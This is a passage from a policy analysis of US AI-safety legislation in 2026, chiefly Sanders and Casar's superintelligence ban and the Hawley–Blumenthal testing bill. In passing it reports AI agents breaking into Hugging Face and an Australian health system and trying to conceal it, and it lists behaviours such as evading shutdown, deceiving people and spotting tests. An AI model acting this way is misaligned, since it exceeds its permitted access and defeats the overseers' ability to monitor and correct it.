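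Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four agreed that warnings such as Hinton's 10% to 20% were not overstated, though they had different dangers in mind. Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at probably "a lot higher than 20%". He said companies were openly trying to build systems that would outperform people at every job, without knowing how to control them, and invited listeners to visit the Washington zoo and see whether the smartest species was in the cages. He said AI was less regulated than sandwiches, and also spoke of a present harm, the death by suicide of a boy who had talked at length with a chatbot.

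Krueger described an "acute crisis", in which three years of warnings had produced little response from governments.

Zeng said that existing AI systems already posed catastrophic risks, well before superintelligence, because people overestimate how much the systems understand. His institute had developed a benchmark with 94 classes of safety threat, and he traced all of them to human behaviour recorded in training data.

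Xue talked mainly about institutions. He said international efforts, including the AI summits and United Nations work, were fragmented and less effective than they should be, and blamed US-China tension and uncertainty about the risks. He also rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the two countries are in an AI race. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* reports that he acknowledged a real geopolitical rivalry but wanted "safe zones" within it where scientists could cooperate on safety.

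Sanders closed by asking countries to work together on AI as they had on nuclear weapons and pandemics. He had invited no sceptics, so the panel's unanimity is little evidence of opinion in the field. The panel was more informative about China, because Xue, who chairs a national committee there, was willing to discuss the risk in public with an American senator, though this does not show what limits Beijing would accept.

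Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected before the panel met. Responsible Statecraft quotes his complaint that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In the same post, according to Domino Theory, he compared the invitation to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also criticised the inclusion of scientists from China. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied to both men that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. He added that competition did not rule out cooperation on safety.

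That is a fair answer to the charge that nobody should talk to Chinese scientists. It does not answer Bessent's other point, because the United States would not set the standard alone under the kind of agreement Sanders wants. Other conservatives had more specific worries. Fox News described the two guests as officials linked to China's science ministry who support Beijing's preferred model of AI governance. Republican senator Dave McCormick, in a Fox interview, called the event "crazy" given Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property. Sharing safety research does require deciding which details would also help a rival build stronger systems.

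Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, had made a different objection around New Year 2026, when Sanders was already calling for a pause on data centres. Benzinga's *Kevin O'Leary Says He Loves Bernie Sanders* reports his view that slower construction would hand China a strategic advantage and amount to surrendering leadership. Sanders rejected the premise in his February speech, saying that nobody should win a race to build an AI that destroys the planet. O'Leary expects the leading country to control the AI it builds, while Sanders fears that it will not.

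Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI that May, and on 11 May Sanders, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, made three demands of them:

1. They should let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines, meaning dangerous AI behaviour that governments agree never to allow.
2. They should ensure that AI models are safe and effective.
3. They should make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, which he defined as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

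Sanders cited Reagan and Gorbachev's arms control talks as a precedent. He was now asking for an international ban on superintelligence, nearly four months before he announced a domestic one.

### Public ownership, then a ban

Sanders's emphasis shifted unevenly. In a Senate speech on 22 June, printed in full in the Congressional Record, he again listed loss of control as one of several expert worries, after jobs, children, privacy, elections and war. His main subject was who should own AI. He argued that companies had trained their models on humanity's accumulated writing, art and conversation without permission, so the public should share in the proceeds. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced the week before, would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies. He estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion and promised an annual dividend of 5%, or $350 billion.

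An independent commission would vote the public's shares and could block harmful decisions, so the fund could support Sanders's safety agenda. It could also undermine that agenda, because citizens who receive a dividend from AI companies have a reason to want those companies to grow, and a ban on their most ambitious product might well reduce the shares' value.

The break-ins of July and August led Sanders to return to the subject of loss of control. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting their companies' own commitments. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause whenever it was scaling too fast to follow its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop developing a model if it reached a "critical" level of risk or capability without adequate safeguards. "That moment is here", Sanders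 wrote, and he asked all three to pause.

He cited the break-ins, a report that AI had created new viruses for the first time, and the CIA director's comparison of AI models to digital nuclear weapons. These are good reasons for alarm, but they do not by themselves show that the conditions in the companies' promises had been met, because those conditions concern specific risk levels and safeguards, which the companies assess themselves. Sanders could reply that this is what is wrong with voluntary promises. He ended by warning that if the companies did not act, he and his colleagues would. On 3 September he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

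Asked on 15 September whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons, Sanders said that AI's potential danger was "probably greater", a stronger comparison than any in his earlier speeches (CBS News, *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*). In the same interview, he said he used AI for research and expected real benefits for healthcare.

Sanders began his "national emergency" speech of 2 December with jobs, as he often had, but this time he said his greatest concern was what advanced AI might do to "the very future of the human race", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He asked senators to ignore his opinion and listen to experts, among them Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that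 he also listed recent events: outages in air travel, banking and email, a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks on Britain, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system.

Of these events, only the Australian case, in which an agent broke into a government system, bears directly on loss of control. AI-assisted attacks are misuse, and an outage can have many causes.

Some outlets covering the speech, including Common Dreams, wrongly reported that Anthropic had halted development of its most advanced models. The company had only delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model, as Phillips (2026) correctly reports in *Call Me A Radical*. Readers of the incorrect reports would think that a leading company had already done what Sanders was demanding.

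### Warnings from people he distrusts

By December, Sanders was making three arguments: the people who build AI say they may lose control of it, even a modest chance of extinction justifies drastic precaution, and billionaires should not make the decision. The first is awkward for him because he told CBS News both that Congress must listen to "the people who have developed this technology" and that the companies' chief executives had been pushing ahead to make as much money as they could. Critics can ask why anyone should believe the executives about extinction if they are so untrustworthy.

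Sanders could answer that a company has some reason not to say its product might kill everyone unless it believes this, since the warning invites regulation and frightens customers. But the warning may also be marketing, as journalists suspected in 2023, and a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The chief executives' statements are therefore weak evidence on their own. Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses because their scientific reputations don't depend on selling AI, and so are the employees who resigned over the risk. The summer's break-ins are better evidence still, since they happened regardless of anyone's motives.

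His argument also depends on AI's builders having said what he attributes to them. He wrote on X that AI's creators give it "a significant chance of eliminating our species". Several do, though Yann LeCun does not. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future". The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 does not support "most scientists", since its even-chance date is 2042 or later. However, "could" is a looser standard than an even chance, and the models have improved a great deal since the survey.

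The largest gap in Sanders's argument is between the AI developers' warnings and his remedy. The findings of S. 4214 include a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and one by Amodei that he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did. The bill's moratorium has no such condition, so Hassabis and Amodei can be right about the danger and still disagree with Sanders about acting first.

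### What a 10% chance would justify

Hinton's estimate appears in the March bill and the December speech. Sanders did not use it to set a precise threshold. He conceded in December that his critics might be right but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". A stronger version of this argument came up at the April panel, where it was that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable.

Most people would accept large costs to avoid a one in ten chance of everyone's death. The harder matter is how much a given measure would reduce that chance. Let *p* be the probability of extinction without the measure, *r* the fraction of that risk it removes, *L* the loss if extinction happens and *C* the cost of the measure. On a simple comparison of averages, the measure is worthwhile if

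*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If *p* is 10% and *L* is the eight billion people now alive, a pause that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% saves 80 million lives on average. If the pause also delays medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year, a five-year pause loses five million lives, far fewer than it saves, but a century-long pause loses 100 million, which is more than it saves. Apart from Hinton's 10% and the world's population, these numbers are invented, and anyone who counts future generations will use a far larger *L*. But the example shows why a temporary pause is easier to defend than a permanent one.

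Sanders responds to concerns about lost medical benefits by saying that AI under proper oversight can benefit healthcare and science, and a ban on superintelligence would still allow weaker systems to provide many of those benefits. His data centre moratorium is harder to defend this way, because hospital software and frontier training run in the same buildings.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on *p*. With the invented costs, the five-year pause breaks even at a probability of about 0.6%. The AI experts' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament, about 3%, would justify the pause, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust all such probabilities, would reject the calculation.

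But the critics' strongest objections concern *r*. If other countries carry on, an American pause may remove very little of the risk. If it lets a less careful developer take the lead, *r* becomes negative and the pause increases the danger. A higher estimate of extinction risk then counts further against the pause. O'Leary's complaint about China is a strong objection here, though he made it about leadership rather than safety. Sanders's export rule and his call for a treaty are attempts to raise *r*, and the case for drastic precaution depends on their working.

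In December he also compared AI to an unsafe toy and to a restaurant that makes its customers ill, both of which the authorities would quickly take off the market. In those cases, however, people have already been harmed. Medicines are a closer comparison, because a manufacturer must show that they are safe and effective before selling them. Sanders used the phrase "safe and effective" in both S. 4214 and his May demands. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a precautionary argument requires. It would be hard to apply to superintelligence, because examiners would have to judge a system more capable than themselves, and today's models have already become better at telling a test from real use.

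### Who should decide

Sanders's objection to billionaires deciding humanity's future doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible can still object to a few very rich people remaking the economy without a vote. That makes it his most widely acceptable claim, but also the one that least supports a pause. An elected government could take charge of AI and then build it as fast as possible, which would meet the democratic objection without reducing the danger.

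This part of the case supports a pause only if public institutions would be more cautious than the companies, and Sanders himself gives reasons to doubt that. His remedy depends on Congress, but in March he told the Senate that Congress had done "not much" about AI. He blamed a corrupt campaign finance system in which the industry had already spent more than $150 million on influence.

Sanders puts his hope in the public, and cites the communities that have blocked data centres. In March he said that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums, but in June he said that more than 50 had, and the two counts are hard to reconcile. He also said in March that these communities were motivated by electricity prices, water and the local environment. A vote against a data centre for those reasons shows that people want a say over AI, but it doesn't show that they share his fear of extinction.

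In December Sanders said that critics who call him alarmist are asking the public to trust "the decency, the honesty" of the men who own the AI companies. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to leave safety to the industry, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument for ordinary safeguards does not depend on executives being honest.

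## The bill to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would turn Sanders's warnings into criminal law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI systems, and create a cabinet department to decide who may resume that work. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

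The two men had announced the bill on 3 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* treats that announcement as the introduction, but Axios reported the same day that the full text was not yet public. The sponsors then changed the central definition before introducing the bill, so descriptions from early September can be wrong about what it would ban.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill mainly by citing July's break-in at Hugging Face. It quoted a message in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote "We should obey collective", and complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Those agents were not superintelligent in the usual sense, so the incident supports the bill's pause and outside monitoring more than its permanent ban.

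### What the ban would cover

Under the bill, a system would count as superintelligent if it met either a performance test or a danger test. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, worded both tests differently from the release that accompanied the bill on 23 September. Orlando Advocate reprints that release in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

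| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | "match or exceed" human cognitive performance | "exceeds" human cognitive performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Danger | Able to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

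The ban described in the September summary would have covered human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban would have applied to a product already on sale.

The new wording only partly answers that objection. The performance test no longer covers a system that merely equals people. But AI abilities develop unevenly, and a language model can recall more than any person while failing at tasks that a child finds easy. By the time a system's weakest abilities reached human level, most of the others would probably be well beyond it, so the system would exceed people in most domains. The test could even cover a system that was still worse than people at many things.

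The sponsors excluded human-level AI from the definition of superintelligence, but that does not make it legal to build. Another part of the bill treats an AI's ability to build its own successors as a forbidden sign of approaching superintelligence. Human researchers can build AI systems, so an AI that matched them could build its own successors. A developer might have to remove that ability, even though it is part of what makes the system human-level.

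The performance test also doesn't consider whether people can control a system, although the sponsors talk mostly about control. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. Under the bill, a company that proved it could control a superhuman system would still be breaking the law. That is defensible if no such proof could be trusted, but it makes the ban broader than the speeches suggest.

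### The precursor characteristics

Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to overthrow a government. Inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities, which the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* list them between them:

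- evading shutdown commands
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

According to HK01, the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding a system that displays these characteristics. Stan (2026) gives a milder account of self-modification in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describing it as a warning sign to watch for. Sanders and Casar also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could make a banned system lawful by removing them.

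This part of the bill would affect companies soonest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already displayed two of the characteristics, since they carried out an unauthorised cyberattack and tried to conceal it. Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", and according to Anthropic's own figures, AI did a quarter of the company's research and development largely by itself in August.

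How many current models the bill would allow depends on what counts as removing a capability. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place for anyone who gets around the refusal. Most products could probably stay on the market if reliable refusal is enough, but few general models would qualify if developers must remove the knowledge itself, because the same chemistry and programming are useful for ordinary work. Deception raises a similar problem, since a poker program that bluffs well deceives humans.

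### The pause and the 10^25 threshold

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and would apply to "advanced" AI systems. The House bill generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard. Nobody could deploy an unreleased system of this kind, or train, modify or fine-tune any such system (fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model). Products already on the market could apparently stay there, but the rule, taken literally, would stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

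A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations for each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 operations,

which puts it right at the limit.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is twice the limit. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, or fifty times the limit. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's threshold of 10^26, GPT-4 would not be covered, while Grok 4 would be at five times the threshold. Sanders and Casar's limit therefore covers systems on the scale of a model more than three years old, as well as companies well behind the leaders.

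The argument for such a low limit is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, developers would need about 1/81 of the original amount after four years.

| Years after the model's release | Compute to match GPT-4 | Compute to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
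| 1 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^24 |

On these figures, a developer staying below the limit could match GPT-4 within a year of GPT-4's release and Grok 4 around the start of 2029. A threshold of 10^25 rather than 10^26 delays a developer by about two years, the time efficiency takes to improve tenfold at this rate. The rate is uncertain and could rise if AI takes over more of the research.

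The bill's remedy is to have the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold annually. To keep covering the same capabilities, the secretary would have to cut it by two-thirds each year, from 10^25 operations to about 1.2 × 10^23 after four years. Enforcement would become much harder as the threshold fell. Suppose one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer would need 10,000 of them for about a month to reach 10^25 operations, and an installation of that size is difficult to hide. Reaching 1.2 × 10^23 would take 100 chips about five weeks, and a great many universities and small companies can get 100 chips.

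The ban on superintelligence applies regardless of compute, so building such a system with 10^24 operations would still be a crime. But the department would have had no reason to examine the project beforehand, because the bill's compute threshold mainly determines whom the government watches. A ban on something this dangerous is of little use if the government discovers the violation afterwards.

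### What would end the pause

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. The executive branch would largely decide when it ended, since the president would appoint the department's secretary. Under Sanders's data centre bill, only Congress could lift the moratorium, by passing further laws.

The bill's sponsors have tied the pause to the creation of the department rather than to any scientific result. A president who disliked the pause could not end it by neglecting the department, because leaving it unstaffed would prolong the pause. Even a hostile administration therefore has a reason to build the department. But it could appoint sympathetic officials and issue undemanding rules, which would end the pause while researchers still had no reliable way to control advanced systems.

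It could also last much longer than they intend. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its component agencies had joined by the following March, but they brought their existing staff. A department of AI would have to recruit specialists whom the companies also want, and "fully staffed" is a hard condition for any government body to meet.

### From a plan to a product

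Once the pause ended, a company that wanted to build an advanced system would have to deal with the department at every stage:

1. It would obtain a charter, without which it could neither build nor sell advanced AI.
2. It would submit a plan before development began.
3. It would develop the system under the department's monitoring for dangerous capabilities.
4. It would obtain final approval before releasing the system to the public.

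The monitoring would continue after a system's release. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. A board of AI experts would advise the department on scientific and technical matters.

The plan and the monitoring may matter more than the final approval. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a regulator that examined only finished products would have been too late to prevent the attack. American drug law similarly requires a manufacturer to get permission before testing a medicine on people, as well as before selling it. The comparison is limited because developers often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce. A company could submit an honest plan and still produce a system it had not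 described.

Sanders and Casar would also have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That is feasible for a model that sits unused on a company's servers. It is much less plausible for a running system that meets the danger test, since a system able to disempower humanity could presumably stop the department from deleting it. The bill therefore depends on catching such systems early.

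### Prison, dissolution and the problem of vagueness

The heaviest penalty for individuals is a fine and up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking certain provisions. Tom's Guide reports that it covers certain company decision-makers and people acting outside any company. Employees who do not make the decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

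The bill's penalties for companies include what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive wanted to build a superintelligence. It could be enough that she went ahead with a training run after engineers warned her that it was likely to produce one. An executive who had no reason to expect that result would have a good defence. In cases between these two, prosecutors could use the statements about extinction that several heads of AI companies have signed to show that they knew of the risk.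 The standard also gives a cautious executive a reason to avoid learning what a model can do, which is another argument for having outsiders do the testing.

Critics call the definition of superintelligence too vague. This objection is strongest for the bill because a person who may go to prison for 20 years should be able to tell what the law forbids. The release does not list the cognitive domains or specify whether to compare AI with an average adult or the best specialist. The choice of domains alone can change whether a system counts as a superintelligence. Suppose an AI system beats people at mathematics, programming and translation but loses to them at negotiation, management, teaching and law. It wins in only three of seven domains, so it does not count as a superintelligence. If an examiner divides mathematics and programming into three branches each, and the AI wins in all of them,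 the same system wins in seven of eleven domains and does count as one.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has replied that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries experts must interpret. He adds that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove that a system is superintelligent. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a public petition, relies on his argument.

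Yampolskiy's reply works well for licensing, because a regulator can publish tests, revise them and tell a company in advance whether its system passes. The reply works less well for prison sentences, which American courts can strike down if the law does not give fair notice of the offence. The recklessness requirement would help, since courts have accepted that proof of a guilty state of mind can make up for some vagueness. The compute threshold would also help because it is a definite number. The law would be least clear for a developer who trained a system far below the threshold, had no department to consult and was surprised by the system's abilities. Congress could resolve much of this uncertainty by letting the department define the domains and the tests, and by punishing only those who ignored its rulings.

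### Lost benefits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, objects that the country would lose the benefits of advanced AI. According to Roll Call, Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems and says he is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

He is right about specialised tools. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less than 10^25 operations, and laboratories could keep building programs like it throughout the pause. But nobody could improve general models until the pause ended. Hospitals and researchers could keep using those already released. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the federal government staffed a department.

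The permanent ban has a different drawback. While it stood, the United States would give up any cures that only a superintelligence could find. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* allowed for this by setting conditions for lifting its prohibition, but Sanders and Casar's bill includes none. A later Congress could repeal the law, but supporters of the 2025 statement who expect the control problem to be solved one day have a reason to prefer the statement's conditional prohibition.

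### Acting before other countries do

The bill would require the AI department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and would make coordination with allies and export controls part of American policy. HK01 suggests that this could lead to restrictions on countries that keep developing such systems outside an agreement. But the domestic ban and pause would not depend on other countries signing one.

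Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This responds to those who want companies to regulate themselves, but it does not address the objection about other countries. Someone who wants strict, compulsory rules could still fear that a halt in the United States would give the lead to a less careful developer.

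Sanders addressed that fear in an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, again citing Reagan's arms control talks with Gorbachev. The precedent supports the bill's diplomacy better than its timing. The treaty that the two leaders signed in 1987 eliminated a class of missiles on both sides and let each country inspect the other, but Reagan negotiated it before scrapping the American missiles.

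The sponsors could make a better argument for going first. Trump told the United Nations that week that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If that is true, the United States could stop for a while and still be ahead when it resumed, and a pause already in force might make an American offer to China more believable. This argument would justify a pause shorter than the lead, but not one with no fixed end, and still less a permanent ban that only one country observed.

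The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence but is critical of their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not say which provisions went too far. Earlier in September he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, so he may well want an agreement before a ban. Sanders's answer to calls for moderation is that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. This analogy leaves out other countries. If a rival continues development and its AI escapes control, Americans would face the same disaster, which is why both the bill's opponents and its sponsors end up arguing about treaties.

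### Supporters and prospects

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill in a statement given to the Associated Press. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path.

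Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer, and the endorsements do not show that any company supports the bill. They still carry some weight, because the endorsers backed a law that could end their own projects and, in the worst case, dissolve their employers. Scholz's support was also narrower than the bill, since he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" rather than permanently.

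The environmental group Food & Water Watch urged people, in its petition *Congress*, to ask their members of Congress to pass the bill. The group based its argument on the risk of human extinction from AI, citing leading scientists who put that risk above 10%.

The Senate version of the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee as of December 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was one of the original House sponsors. After the midterms, she called for a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress.

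S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill that month under a new number. The Associated Press described the September version as unlikely to pass under Republican control. Democratic committee chairs could at least give the new bill a hearing, though most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

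## Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration

Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025, almost a year before Sanders introduced his ban. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test the most powerful AI systems and help Congress judge whether any could "pose existential threats to humanity". The Trump administration, by contrast, prefers voluntary agreements with the companies.

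### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit in Sanders and Casar's bill. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

A developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the department its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone who refused, or who released a system while refusing, would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

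Testers working in classified conditions would try to break each system's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those they expect attackers to use. They would then send the developer a formal report on the risks they found. The sponsors may have chosen the Energy Department because it already oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

However, the bill would only require developers to take part in the tests and hand over information before releasing a system, so a company could lawfully release one that had done badly. It could also keep using such a system internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Such a rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

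Like the Sanders–Casar threshold, this one would become less effective as training became more efficient. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

### What the department would look for

S. 2938 defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, and could potentially alter itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also counts. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, superhuman performance alone would be enough. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is vague too, but this matters less because officials would mainly use it to know what to look for, and nobody would go to prison for building a system that meets it.

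The department would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries, "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge), threats to critical infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. It also covers attempts at any of these.

The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. A chatbot that answered in English when told to use French would qualify, though it would fall far short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. If the department counted all such incidents equally, the totals would be alarming but a poor measure of extinction risk, so its testers would need to grade incidents by severity.

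Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it at least once a year. The plan would have to:

- recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results
- propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing
- explain how the rules could keep up as developers learn to do more with less compute
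- say whether oversight needs a new office, a new agency or more money
- assess whether the tested systems could escape oversight, approach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence, with options for responding.

The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", which is remarkable in a Republican bill. Hawley and Blumenthal raise nationalization as a security measure, whereas Sanders wants public ownership of AI companies mainly to share their wealth. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

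Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, became a cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026. The blog post *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), from Chemical Facility Security News, suggested that her seat on the Senate commerce committee might help the bill get a hearing, but that the industry's opposition could still stop it. In June the bill was still in that committee, and Blackburn was its only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

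### How other bills define catastrophe

Blackburn included a version of the testing programme in her own much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, named for the initials of its full title. An early outline, the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, would also have required large developers to write protocols against catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The table of contents in her 2026 draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, no longer lists a title on catastrophic risk, but it still lists the testing programme under nearly the same headings as S. 2938.

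In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a House discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department would check whether large developers followed their own safety plans and whether those plans were adequate. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines for breaking the transparency rules could reach $1 million a day, the same as Hawley's minimum fine.

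The two House members followed this in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines the terms much more precisely.

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Does not use the term; refers to existential risk | Defined broadly, as one kind of adverse incident |
| Blackburn's outline | Requires protocols against it; gives no definition | Named as something the testing programme would study |
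| Summary of the Great American draft | Listed among the defined terms, without the definition | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Evading control is one possible cause; loss of control is a critical safety incident |

The FRONTIER Act's definition also requires that the risk be foreseeable and that the developer's model contribute materially to the harm. The model could cause the harm by evading control, by helping someone make a weapon, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Extinction would qualify, but so would a single accident that injured 51 people. This low threshold brings dangerous systems under scrutiny before they can threaten everyone, but it also means that a politician who quotes the bill's "catastrophic risk" may not be talking about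 human survival.

The test for acceptable safety is harder to apply. A developer must reduce the risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, weighing the probability and size of both. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, that would be 800,000 expected deaths, and the developer would have to show benefits worth more than that. But researchers cannot agree whether the risk from AI is 1% or 25%, so an auditor could hardly confirm a figure of 0.01%. The test works better for smaller disasters, where there is past experience to draw on.

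The Commerce Department could raise Obernolte and Trahan's threshold above 10^26 operations but could not lower it. If smaller models became as dangerous as today's largest, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

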